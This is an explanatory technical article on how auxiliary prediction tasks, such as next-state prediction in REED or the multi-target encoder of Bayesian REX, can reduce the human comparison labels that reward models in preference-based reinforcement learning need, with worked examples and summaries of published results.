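# Auxiliary prediction tasks that reduce the human preference labels a reward model needs

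## How does a reward model learn from human comparisons?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward that works. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. But people can usually watch two attempts at such a task and tell which one went better. A *reward model* is a neural network that learns from these comparisons to output a reward for whatever the agent does, and the agent trains on that reward.

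Comparing clips takes human time. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds per comparison on average, for a total of between half an hour and five hours per experiment. Auxiliary prediction tasks are one attempt to reduce that time. The network that learns from the comparisons also learns to predict something that needs no human answer, such as the situation that follows an action, in the hope that it will then need fewer comparisons.

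### From a choice to a number

At each time step the agent receives a *state*, which for a simulated walking robot might be the angles and speeds of its joints, and chooses an *action*, such as the forces to apply at those joints. It chooses actions using a *policy*, here another neural network. A *segment* is a short stretch of consecutive states and actions, often 50 steps. A person compares two segments and either picks the better one or calls them equal, and each such judgement is one *preference label*.

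The reward model takes one state and one action and outputs one number, $\hat r(s,a)$. Nobody ever labels that number directly. The link between the numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. For segments A and B it gives the probability that a person prefers A as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^B, a_t^B)}$$

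So the model adds up the rewards in each segment, and the segment with the larger sum gets the higher probability. Training compares these probabilities with the labels through the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labelled pairs:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\big[\, y_A \log P(A \succ B) + y_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

Here $y_A = 1$ and $y_B = 0$ if the person chose A, the reverse if the person chose B, and both are 0.5 for a tie.

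Suppose the reward model outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for the three steps of segment A, and 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3 for the three steps of segment B. The sums are 1.0 and 0.2. The predicted probability that the person chooses A is $e^{1.0}/(e^{1.0}+e^{0.2})$, or 2.718 divided by 3.940, which is 0.69. If the person chose A, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$, and the training step pushes the two sums apart. If the person chose B, the loss is $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$, and the training step pushes the sums towards each other. The gradient is more than twice as large in the second case.

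The push is the same for all three steps of a segment because only the sum enters the formula. Outputs of 1.0, 0 and 0 for segment A would have produced the same loss. A label therefore doesn't show which step made the segment good, and with 50-step segments it constrains only the difference between two sums of fifty numbers. It takes many labels on overlapping kinds of behaviour to work out which steps made a segment good. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the loss unchanged if the segments have equal length, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues normalize the learned rewards to a mean of zero before the agent trains on them.

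The formula also implies that people almost never pick the worse segment when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues thought their raters could make mistakes even on easy pairs, so they assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random. This assumption would change the 0.69 above to 0.67, and it keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%.

### The PEBBLE loop

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of the agent's behaviour, and the agent uses the reward model to improve that behaviour, so the two have to train in turns. Most studies of auxiliary tasks use the arrangement developed in *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021).

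PEBBLE starts training without human feedback, because an untrained policy moves more or less at random and clips of random movement give a person little to judge. The agent spends roughly the first 10,000 steps exploring, with a substitute reward for reaching unfamiliar states. This reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far. Every transition (a state, the action, and the state that followed) goes into the *replay buffer*, the store of everything the agent has experienced.

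The loop then pauses at fixed intervals, about every 20 episodes on the walking tasks, to collect preferences from the teacher. It first draws a large number of candidate segment pairs from the buffer. PEBBLE trains three reward networks, an *ensemble*, and averages their outputs to reduce some of their individual errors. The ensemble also allows *disagreement sampling*, in which each network computes its own preference probability for every candidate pair, and the teacher labels the pairs with the largest variance among the three. An answer for a pair with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 will show that at least one network is badly wrong, while an answer for a pair with probabilities of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69 will probably change little.

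By default, PEBBLE instead picked pairs whose predicted preference was closest to fifty-fifty. This differs from picking pairs on which the networks disagree, because three networks that all output 0.5 are maximally uncertain but agree completely. Lee and colleagues found that both rules beat random choice on a four-legged walking task but gave no extra gain on two easier tasks. Christiano and colleagues, who had used ensemble variance earlier, called it a crude approximation and reported that it made results worse on some tasks.

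After each round of new labels, the reward networks take gradient steps on the loss above, using all labels collected so far. The transitions in the buffer still carry rewards from an older version of the reward model, so an agent that learns from them is trained on several inconsistent reward functions at once. Christiano and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but those algorithms need far more of it. PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every stored transition each time the reward model changes. This *relabelling* lets the policy train on old and new experience together, using soft actor-critic (SAC), until the next round of questions. In Lee and colleagues' tests on the four-legged walker, relabelling brought a large improvement and the exploration phase a further one.

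Fifty labels on pairs of 50-step segments cover at most 5,000 steps, which is half of what is recorded in the exploration phase alone, so much of the buffer remains unlabeled.

### How to count the labels saved

A method saves labels if its policy does as well as a rival's after fewer comparisons, or better after the same number. Measuring this takes many training runs, usually ten per setting, and a numerical score for the final behaviour. People are too slow to label that many runs and don't supply such a score, so nearly all the experiments use a *simulated teacher*. This is a program that has access to the task's true reward, which the agent never sees, and answers each question by comparing the total true reward of the options.

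Because a program that always answers correctly is a poor stand-in for a person, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a benchmark with six simulated teachers, one perfect and five that each differ from it in one way.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the larger sum of true rewards |
| Stochastic, or noisy | Picks at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, computed from true rewards |
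| Mistake | Gives the oracle's answer but flips it 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer when both segments earn too little |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the two sums are close |
| Myopic | Discounts earlier steps, by a factor of 0.9 for each step back from the end |

The myopic teacher puts about two thirds of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step segment. The equal teacher's threshold for calling two segments close scales with the current policy's average return (its total reward per episode). With 50-step segments in 1,000-step episodes, the threshold is 0.5% of that return. Lee and colleagues found that wrong answers, from the mistake and stochastic teachers, often substantially hurt PEBBLE's performance. Ties and skipped questions did not, and they improved performance on the four-legged walker.

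Later papers have mostly kept these definitions. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, restates the oracle, equal and mistake teachers in the same form. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) is one exception. Its skip teacher discards a random 10% of the questions, which is a milder handicap than skipping questions where both segments are bad.

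All six teachers form their preferences from a sum of per-step rewards, as the reward model assumes, but people may not. The true reward is also "true" only by the benchmark's definition. For example, Lee and colleagues noticed that an agent trained directly on the reward for one walking task reached the maximum score while hopping on one leg.

The tasks come from two collections of simulated environments. The DeepMind Control Suite provides locomotion tasks, and the ones that recur are walker-walk (a two-legged figure), quadruped-walk and cheetah-run. Meta-World provides manipulation tasks for a robot arm, such as pressing a button, opening a drawer or sweeping an object into a hole. The manipulation tasks are harder to teach, and experiments on them use thousands of labels, while locomotion experiments use tens or hundreds. The amount of behavior the teacher watches for each label also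 varies. On Meta-World, the segments shown to the teacher were 10 steps long in the PEBBLE experiments, 25 in the B-Pref experiments and 50 in those of Metcalf and colleagues.

### Normalised return

Raw rewards differ in scale from task to task, so the studies divide by what a policy achieves when it trains on the true reward. The version that matters most for auxiliary tasks is the one in Metcalf and colleagues:

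$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\text{true reward of the policy trained on the learned reward, at time } t}{\text{true reward of the policy trained on the true reward, at time } t}$$

Because the index $t$ runs over the whole of training, the normalised return depends on how fast the policy improves as well as how good it ends up. If the ratio is 0.4 for the first quarter of training and 1 from then on, the average is 0.85. If the ratio stays at 0.4 for three quarters of training before it reaches 1, the average is only 0.55, although the final policy is just as good. A score of 0.66 therefore does not mean that the trained robot walks two thirds as well as one trained on the true reward. A high score can reflect fast learning, a good final policy or some of both, and only the learning curves distinguish these cases.

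Lee and colleagues use the same name for a different measure. They compare returns after training has converged, but on Meta-World they report the share of successful attempts instead. Numbers from the two papers should therefore not be ranked together.

The ratio can also exceed 1, because a learned reward is sometimes easier to learn from than the true one. Christiano and colleagues saw this and suggested it might happen because the reward model gives credit to behaviour that usually comes shortly before success.

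### A second loss on shared layers

A reward model has two parts. The *encoder*, which is most of the network, turns a state and an action into a vector, the *embedding*. The *head*, often a single layer, turns the embedding into a reward. An *auxiliary task* adds another head to the same encoder, with its own target and its own loss. Training can minimise a weighted sum of the two,

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

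or alternate between them. In both cases the auxiliary loss changes the encoder, and the reward head has to work with whatever embedding results. The agent never uses the auxiliary head's output, and once training ends the head can go.

Auxiliary prediction tasks come from ordinary reinforcement learning, where rewards may be rare but every transition offers something to predict. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) trained agents that also learned to predict the next reward and to change the pixels in parts of their view. On a set of three-dimensional maze games, these agents matched the best score of an agent without these tasks about ten times faster on average. In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) gave each prediction task its own decoder on a shared encoder. They found that on Atari games,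 even predicting targets unrelated to reward, such as which action led from one frame to the next, could speed up learning.

Those losses helped train the network that chooses actions. In *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) instead added a loss of this kind to the reward model. To their knowledge, they were the first to do so.

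## What can a prediction task without human labels teach a reward model?

A training run collects at least 500,000 steps, and fifty labels cover at most 5,000 of them. The agent trains on every step, so the reward model has to score them all, and at least 99% of its scores are extrapolated from the steps that a person judged.

If a reward model's encoder gives two inputs nearly the same embedding, the head gives them nearly the same reward, so a label on one also affects the prediction for the other. When preference labels alone train the encoder, the model has to learn both which situations are similar and which are good from those 5,000 labelled steps. The argument for auxiliary tasks is that only judging what is good or bad requires a person. The model can learn which situations lead to one another and which actions have similar outcomes from the unlabelled transitions, which are a hundred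 times more numerous than the labelled steps.

Each time Metcalf and colleagues update the reward model, they train its encoder on every transition in the buffer, then fit a single linear layer on top of it to the labels. They point out that the reward is still learned from the same number of labels, because the extra data trains only the encoder. They also train the encoder before choosing the next pairs for the teacher to compare, so that choice already benefits from the newer embedding.

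### A corridor of twelve cells

A small example shows where the saving comes from. A corridor has twelve cells and bends back on itself in a U:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

A wall separates the two rows except at the right-hand end, where cell 6 opens onto cell 7. Cells 1 and 12 are next to each other across the wall, but the path between them takes eleven steps. A person wants a robot to reach cell 12 and prefers cells that are fewer steps away from it. For simplicity, each comparison is between two single cells.

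If the reward model treats the cells as twelve unrelated items, there are 12! = 479,001,600 possible orders of preference. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number that remain. Since $\log_2 12! = 28.8$, the person has to answer at least 29 questions.

Suppose the robot first wanders up and down the corridor, and we train an encoder to predict the number of steps between any two cells it visited. If the encoder represents each cell as a single number, it can get every step count right only by placing the cells in walking order, with cell 1 at position 1, cell 2 at position 2 and so on (or the reverse). If the reward also rises steadily in one direction along that line, only two preference orders are possible, and one correct comparison decides between them.

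The head here is one weight $w$, and the reward of a cell is $w$ times its position. Suppose the person prefers cell 9 to cell 4, and training on that answer raises $w$ from 0 to 0.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the model now gives a probability of 0.92 that cell 9 is preferred to cell 4. It also gives a probability of 0.62 that cell 12 is preferred to cell 11, a pair nobody compared, and it ranks all 66 pairs correctly.

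The same linear head does badly on raw coordinates. If its inputs are the column and row of each cell, a label ranking cell 12 above cell 1 changes only the weight on the row, because the two cells share a column. All six cells of the bottom row then get the same reward, so a robot in cell 7 gains nothing by moving towards cell 12. More labels don't fix this, because the reward has to rise with the column number in the top row and fall with it in the bottom row, which a linear head can't represent. A deep encoder could learn each cell's position along the corridor from preference labels alone, but it would use some of those labels to learn the corridor's shape, which the robot could have learned without labels by walking through it.

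Going from 29 comparisons to one is the best case, and it requires the right embedding and a reward that rises all the way along it. Suppose instead that the person has a favourite spot somewhere in the corridor and likes cells less the farther they are from it. The person's preference between two cells then depends on which side of the cells' midpoint the favourite spot lies. The twelve cells have 21 distinct midpoints, so 22 orders are possible (leaving out ties), and five well-chosen questions are enough to identify the right one.

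Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out the general case. They assume $n$ items with known positions in a $d$-dimensional space, and a person who ranks them by their distance from some ideal point. The number of possible rankings then grows like $n^{2d}$, compared with $n!$ for unrelated items. Their algorithm uses a new comparison only when the positions and earlier answers don't already determine the result. On average, it needs a constant multiple of $d \log n$ comparisons, while ordinary sorting needs about $n \log n$. They compare it to an eye doctor who can pick among millions of possible lenses by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times, because the doctor understands how the lenses are related.

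Their result also depends on how the questions are chosen. If the pairs are random, almost every pair has to be compared before the ranking is certain. Even in one dimension, a 50% chance of identifying the ranking requires comparing at least half of all pairs. This probably overstates how much random questions hurt a reward model, since an agent can behave well without the exact order of nearly equal states. But it is a reason to expect an auxiliary task to help more when the method also selects its questions, as disagreement sampling does.

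### What the labels still have to supply

Suppose a second person wants the robot at cell 1. The robot's movements, the step counts, the auxiliary loss and the embedding stay the same. Only the answer to the comparison changes, which flips the sign of $w$. The auxiliary loss contains no preference label, so the reward model needs at least one comparison, however much unlabelled data it has.

The algorithm in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) first gathers exploratory trajectories that cover the whole feature space, then collects human feedback in parallel, and finally fits a reward. Because the exploration doesn't depend on a reward, the same trajectories can be reused for several rewards.

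The reward model can rank cells wrongly when the person cares about something that the auxiliary task ignores. Suppose the floor of cell 7 is wet, and the person would rather see the robot in any other cell. In the step-count embedding, cell 7 sits between cells 6 and 8, so a linear head must give it a reward between theirs. At $w = 0.5$, the model gives a probability of only 0.38 that the person prefers cell 6 to cell 7. When the person prefers cell 6, training on that label lowers $w$, which shrinks the reward differences that correctly order all the other cells and still leaves cell 7 above cell 6.

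A more flexible head could learn a dip at position 7. A smooth dip lowers cells 6 and 8 as well, though, until further labels correct them. The encoder can also drop the colour of the floor altogether, since colour doesn't help to predict step counts. In that case the head can learn at best that position 7 is bad, and it has no way to apply this to a wet floor elsewhere. (If water slowed the robot down, the step counts would reflect it. The problem is with things that matter to the person and make no difference to the prediction.)

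Enough labels about wet floors can restore colour information to the embedding if the preference loss also trains the encoder, but not if the encoder is frozen.

### Bounds on the number of labels

Learning theory has results on how many comparisons the head needs once the features are fixed, and on what it takes to learn those features from other tasks.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a reward that is linear in $d$ known features, $r(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$. In the terms used here, $\phi$ is a frozen encoder and $\theta$ is the head. Let $\hat\theta$ be the head that best explains $n$ comparisons, and $\theta^*$ the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

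$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The number of comparisons needed to reach a given error therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. An encoder that works as well with 8 features as another does with 64 should need about an eighth of the labels. The same rate holds for comparisons of whole segments, where the features are summed over the steps.

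The subscript $\Sigma$ stands for the average of the squared feature differences between the compared items (a matrix, so it also records how the features vary together). It means that the error only counts in directions in which those items differed. If no comparison involved a wet cell and a dry one, the bound does not limit the weight on wetness. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which an agent that maximises the best-fitting reward falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons it has. They instead score behaviour by the lowest reward consistent with the data. If the comparisons also cover the features that good behaviour involves, the agent's shortfall then shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, which they prove is the best possible worst-case rate up to a constant factor.

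That analysis takes the features as given. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, bound the error from learning them on $T$ tasks that share one encoder, with $n$ examples each. Averaged over those tasks, the part of the bound due to learning the encoder shrinks like $1/\sqrt{nT}$, and the part due to learning the heads shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. To extend the bound to a new task, they assume that all the tasks are drawn at random from one common source. Part of the bound for the new task then shrinks only with the number of tasks, however many examples each has. A reward model with one auxiliary task has a $T$ of about one, so this bound guarantees very little for it, even with millions of examples.

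A later result suits the situation better. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, also learn an encoder from $t$ tasks with $n$ examples each, and then fit a new head to $m$ examples of a new task. Up to logarithmic factors, the error on the new task is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H}) + t\,C(\mathcal{F})}{nt}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m}}$$

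$C(\mathcal{H})$ measures the complexity of the encoder, and $C(\mathcal{F})$ that of a head. For a reward model, $n$ is the number of unlabelled transitions and $m$ the number of preference labels. With enough transitions, the left-hand term becomes negligible, and the model only needs enough labels to learn the head. A model that learns from the labels alone has an error of order $\sqrt{(C(\mathcal{H}) + C(\mathcal{F}))/m}$, so it needs enough labels to learn the encoder as well.

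Tripuraneni and colleagues bound the error for logistic regression, which the Bradley-Terry model reduces to when the reward is linear. If $r$ features are enough to summarise $d$ raw inputs, the bound with $m$ labels falls from the order of $\sqrt{d/m}$ to $\sqrt{r/m}$. With 100 inputs and 5 features, reaching the same bound would take a twentieth of the labels.

The factor $\nu$, which they call task diversity, is relevant to the earlier wet cell example. It measures how well the training tasks together cover the features that the new task might need. If no training task uses some feature, nothing in the training data distinguishes an encoder that has it from one that doesn't, and transfer fails when the new task depends on that feature. With linear heads, the training tasks have to span $r$ directions to cover $r$ features, and predicting a single number covers only one. By this reasoning,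 next-state prediction should do better than predicting a single count, because each coordinate of the next state works like a separate task, but it would still miss features that don't affect the next state.

Deep reward models break most of the assumptions behind these bounds:

- The same features have to underlie both the auxiliary task and the person's preferences. That is an assumption about the person, and nobody can check it in advance.
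- The inputs have to follow the same distribution in both tasks. During preference learning the policy keeps changing, and disagreement sampling deliberately picks unusual pairs for labelling.
- The training has to find the encoder and heads with the lowest possible loss, whereas gradient descent on a deep network comes with no such guarantee.
- The encoder has to stay fixed while the head learns. Many reward models continue to train it on the labels. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave this case to future work, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT, their main example from language modelling, can train its features too.

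So the bounds are a reason to expect that a reward model with a good embedding will need fewer labels, and that this advantage will be lost if the embedding is missing a needed feature. They can't be used to predict how well a four-legged walker will perform after 50 labels.

### Five targets on one encoder

The 2022 paper by Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald had a forerunner in imitation learning, a related field where an agent learns from recorded demonstrations. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), Brown, Coleman and colleagues presented Bayesian REX, a method that trains a reward model's encoder on the preference loss together with four targets that need no human labels.

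They tested it on five Atari games. For each game, they took 12 demonstrations by partly trained agents and ranked them by the true game score, which gives 66 preference labels, one for each pair. The network takes four successive greyscale frames with the score masked out, 28,224 pixels in all, and compresses them into an embedding of 64 numbers. The reward depends only on the state.

| Target | Input | Prediction | What it makes the embedding keep |
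|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | Embeddings of two successive states | The action between them | The agent's own movement |
| Forward dynamics | Embedding of a state, and the action | The embedding that follows, for five steps in a row | Short-term changes in the surroundings |
| Temporal distance | Embeddings of two states from one demonstration | The number of steps between them | Long-term progress |
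| Image reconstruction | Embedding of a state | The original frames | All visible aspects of the state |
| Ranking | Embeddings from two demonstrations | Which demonstration ranks higher | What separates better play from worse |

The four label-free targets partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. An encoder can do well on inverse dynamics while ignoring everything the agent doesn't control, such as an approaching enemy. Adding forward dynamics restores that information. With forward dynamics alone, an encoder could predict the next embedding perfectly by giving every frame the same one, but it would then fail at the other targets, including temporal distance.

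Image reconstruction is meant to keep the embedding from losing information, but it is hard to verify that it does. When Brown and colleagues turned Space Invaders embeddings back into pictures, the enemy ships appeared but the player's ship seemed to be missing. They thought the embedding probably did contain the ship and the reconstruction left it out. In Enduro, a racing game, some numbers in the embedding rose when the agent overtook a car and others fell when a car overtook the agent, which is close to how the game keeps score.

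The reward head and every auxiliary head except the image decoder are single layers, so the design favours information in a form that the reward head can use. Training minimises a weighted sum of all five losses. Brown and colleagues set the weights by trial to balance the losses.

Unlike in the argument at the start of this section, the encoder is trained on no behaviour beyond what the teacher ranked, because the label-free targets use snippets of the same 12 demonstrations that supply the labels. Any gain has to come from learning more from those demonstrations. Brown and colleagues suggest exploratory trajectories as a future improvement.

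After this training they freeze everything but the last layer. The reward of a state becomes $w^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is the state's embedding and $w$ is a vector of 64 weights. The total reward of a demonstration is then $w^\top \Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the sum of its embeddings. The program computes $\Phi$ once per demonstration and can then test any candidate $w$ against all the labels with 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. If the encoder could still change, each test would require running the whole network on every frame of every demonstration.

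Brown and colleagues use this speed to draw a large sample of weight vectors, in which vectors that explain the labels better appear more often. A laptop produces 100,000 of them in about five minutes. The spread of the sample shows how uncertain the reward remains given the labels. In Breakout, a policy that never releases the ball scores nothing, yet the sampled rewards gave it a mean predicted return of 41.2, against 13.9 for the best of four ordinary policies. Brown and colleagues then ranked one such game below the original twelve demonstrations and one good game above them, and drew a new sample. The mean predicted return fell to −5.0 for the policy that never releases the ball and rose to 26.3 for the best ordinary policy. A few more rankings are enough to correct the head when the embedding represents the two behaviours differently.

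### Which targets helped

Brown and colleagues compared encoders trained with the ranking loss alone, the four label-free losses alone, and all five losses. The head used the same 66 labels each time. For each encoder, they trained one agent on the average of the sampled rewards and another on the most probable sampled reward. The table gives the higher of the two agents' scores, each averaged over 30 games.

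| Game | Best demonstration | Ranking loss only | Label-free losses only | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

Adding the label-free losses to the ranking loss raised the score in three games and lowered it in two. The only large gain was 37% in Beam Rider, while the Space Invaders score fell by about a quarter. The small gain in Enduro depends on the choice of reward. With all five losses, one agent scored 488 and the other 135, while both agents scored above 470 with the ranking loss alone. (The paper's main results list the 488 under the average reward, but its ablation table swaps the two columns.) Each score is an average over 30 plays, which doesn't show how much it would change if the whole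 training were repeated. Every version had 66 labels, so the comparison measures better play from the same labels, which is a weaker result than the same play from fewer labels.

When the embedding was trained on the label-free losses alone, the agents in Beam Rider, Enduro and Space Invaders did worse than the best demonstration they had learned from. The linear head still had its 66 labeled comparisons, so either the frozen embedding lacked the information that determines the score, or the head couldn't extract it from so few comparisons. This looks like the wet cell example in a real game, and using four different prediction targets didn't prevent it. Brown and colleagues say that detecting when an embedding lacks a relevant feature is an open problem.

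They didn't test the four targets one at a time. In *Auxiliary Tasks Speed Up Learning PointGoal Navigation*, Ye, Batra and colleagues (2020) tested two of them separately, though on the network that chooses the actions and not on a reward model. Their simulated robot has to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house using a camera and a position sensor. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines success with the directness of the route. After 40 million frames, the robot scored 0.545 without an auxiliary task, 0.564 with temporal distance and 0.588 with inverse dynamics. In a third task, the network has to pick out the true future observations from a set of others, given the actions in between. With this task, the robot scored 0.628 when the prediction covered one step and 0.663 when it covered 16.

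Combining tasks added little. Training on five horizons at once gained 0.02 over the 16-step version, and adding inverse dynamics and temporal distance gained another 0.01. Ye and colleagues suspect that losses on the same shared layers compete, which would also fit the drop in Space Invaders. The tasks may rank differently for reward models, because a robot that has to steer needs to keep track of its own movement, while a reward model needs to only if the person cares how the robot moves.

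## How is a reward model trained to predict the next state?

Metcalf and colleagues call their method REED, short for *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics*. In its auxiliary task, the network predicts the embedding of the next state from the embedding of the current state and action.

REED takes this task from self-predictive representations (SPR), a method for agents that play Atari games. In SPR, an encoder embeds the current frame, and a *transition model* combines that embedding with the action to predict the embedding of the next frame. The transition model then repeats this step, using its own prediction and the next action, until it has predicted five steps ahead. In *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020) gave their agent 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. The agent's median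 score was 0.415, against 0.346 for the same agent without the prediction loss, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert human scores 1.

### The layers

PEBBLE's reward model joins the raw state and action into one list of numbers and passes the list through the network. Next-state prediction needs an embedding of the state alone, because otherwise the target would also depend on the action that the agent takes next. Metcalf and colleagues therefore give the state and the action an encoder each and combine the results afterwards. For walker-walk, the layers have these sizes:

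| Layer | Input | Output | Which loss uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State encoder $f_s$ | State | 20 numbers | Both |
| Action encoder $f_a$ | Action | 10 numbers | Both |
| State-action encoder $f_{sa}$ (three layers) | These 30 numbers | Embedding of 256 numbers | Both |
| Reward head | Embedding | Reward between −1 and 1 | Preference |
| Dynamics layer $g$ | Embedding | 20 numbers | Auxiliary |
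| Projection layer $p$ | 20 numbers | 5 numbers | Auxiliary |
| Prediction layer $q$ | 5 numbers | 5 numbers | Auxiliary |

The three auxiliary layers have 5,275 parameters in total, less than 4% as many as the state-action encoder. Other tasks use the same layout with different sizes. For camera images, the state encoder starts with convolutional layers.

For one transition $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ from the replay buffer, the network computes

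$$z_t = f_{sa}\big(f_s(s_t), f_a(a_t)\big), \qquad \hat y_{t+1} = q\big(p(g(z_t))\big), \qquad y_{t+1} = p\big(f_s(s_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $z_t$ is the embedding that the reward head also uses, $\hat y_{t+1}$ is the prediction, and $y_{t+1}$ is the target. The model computes the target by passing the actual next state through the same state encoder and projection layer that it uses for the prediction.

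Metcalf and colleagues deliberately use a single linear layer as the dynamics layer, so that as much of the useful information as possible ends up in the embedding. A deep dynamics network could compute the next state from an embedding that merely repeated the state and the action, and such an embedding would not help the reward head.

A walking robot's state is a short list of joint readings, so the network could instead predict the next readings directly. Training can't alter that target, unlike an embedding. But predicting the embedding allows the same design to work for images, where the network would otherwise have to predict every pixel.

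### The distillation loss

Metcalf and colleagues tried two auxiliary losses. The simpler one, which they call distillation, is the negative cosine similarity between the prediction and the target:

$$L_{\text{SS}} = -\cos\big(\hat y_{t+1}, \text{sg}(y_{t+1})\big), \qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, a prediction of (3, 4) and a target of (4, 3) have a cosine of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the loss is −0.96. A prediction of (6, 8) has the same loss, because the loss depends only on direction.

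The *stop-gradient*, sg, leaves the target's value unchanged but makes the training step treat the target as a constant. Without it, training could also lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. The easiest way to make the two agree everywhere is to give every state nearly the same embedding, a failure called *collapse*. A constant embedding would have the lowest possible loss, −1. The stop-gradient makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, because each training step still changes the state encoder through the prediction, and the next target comes from that changed encoder.

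SPR has further protection against collapse. It computes targets with a second encoder, whose weights can be a slow moving average of the first encoder's. When the agent trained on randomly shifted and recoloured frames, Schwarzer and colleagues got the best results by making the second encoder an exact copy of the first, as REED does. They suspected that the copy worked because the reinforcement learning loss trained the encoder at the same time and discouraged collapse. REED doesn't alter its inputs, and it applies the preference loss only after the auxiliary training steps, so it lacks both safeguards. REED's distillation version collapsed on Meta-World tasks when the inputs were numerical states.

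Schwarzer and colleagues also changed the parts of SPR one at a time:

| Version | Median score |
|---|---|
| Full SPR, up to five steps ahead | 0.415 |
| No SPR loss | 0.346 |
| One step ahead | 0.301 |
| No stop-gradient on the target | 0.278 |
| No prediction of later frames | 0.271 |
| No projection and prediction layers | 0.171 |
| Squared distance instead of cosine | 0.040 |

The squared distance probably did so badly because the network can reduce it by shrinking all embeddings towards zero, which doesn't change their cosine similarity. Every altered version had a lower median score than the agent without the SPR loss, so a badly designed auxiliary loss can hurt performance. The median depends on a handful of games, though, and one-step prediction still had a higher mean score than the agent without the SPR loss (0.570 compared with 0.480). These results are for a network that chooses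 actions in Atari games, so they support REED's design only indirectly.

### The contrastive loss

The contrastive loss also compares the target with the other states in the minibatch. A minibatch of $N$ transitions has $N$ predictions and $N$ targets. For transition $i$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{C}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\hat y_i, y_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{v \neq y_i} \exp\big(\cos(v, y_i)/\tau\big)}$$

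where $\hat y_i$ and $y_i$ are the prediction and target for that transition, and $v$ runs over the other $2N-1$ vectors in the minibatch, including $\hat y_i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in cosine matter, and Metcalf and colleagues set it to 0.005. All targets count as constants, as in the distillation loss. In this version the published code leaves out the prediction layer $q$.

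(The formula printed in the paper can be read as dropping the correct pair from the denominator. The version above keeps it, as does NT-Xent, the standard loss that Metcalf and colleagues say they use.)

Take a minibatch of two transitions, and suppose the first target $y_1$ has the following cosines with the other three vectors:

| Vector | Cosine with $y_1$ | Cosine / 0.005 | Share of the denominator |
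|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat y_1$, the correct prediction | 0.97 | 194 | 0.867 |
| $\hat y_2$, the prediction for the other transition | 0.96 | 192 | 0.117 |
| $y_2$, the target of the other transition | 0.95 | 190 | 0.016 |

The loss is $-\ln 0.867 = 0.14$. If the cosine of $\hat y_2$ rises from 0.96 to 0.98, the share of the correct prediction falls to 0.119 and the loss rises to 2.13. The distillation loss for the first transition is −0.97 in both cases, because it does not depend on the other transition.

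A difference of 0.01 matters because the temperature is low. At a temperature of 0.5, the correct prediction's share for the original three cosines would be only 0.34, barely more than the one-third expected from a random guess.

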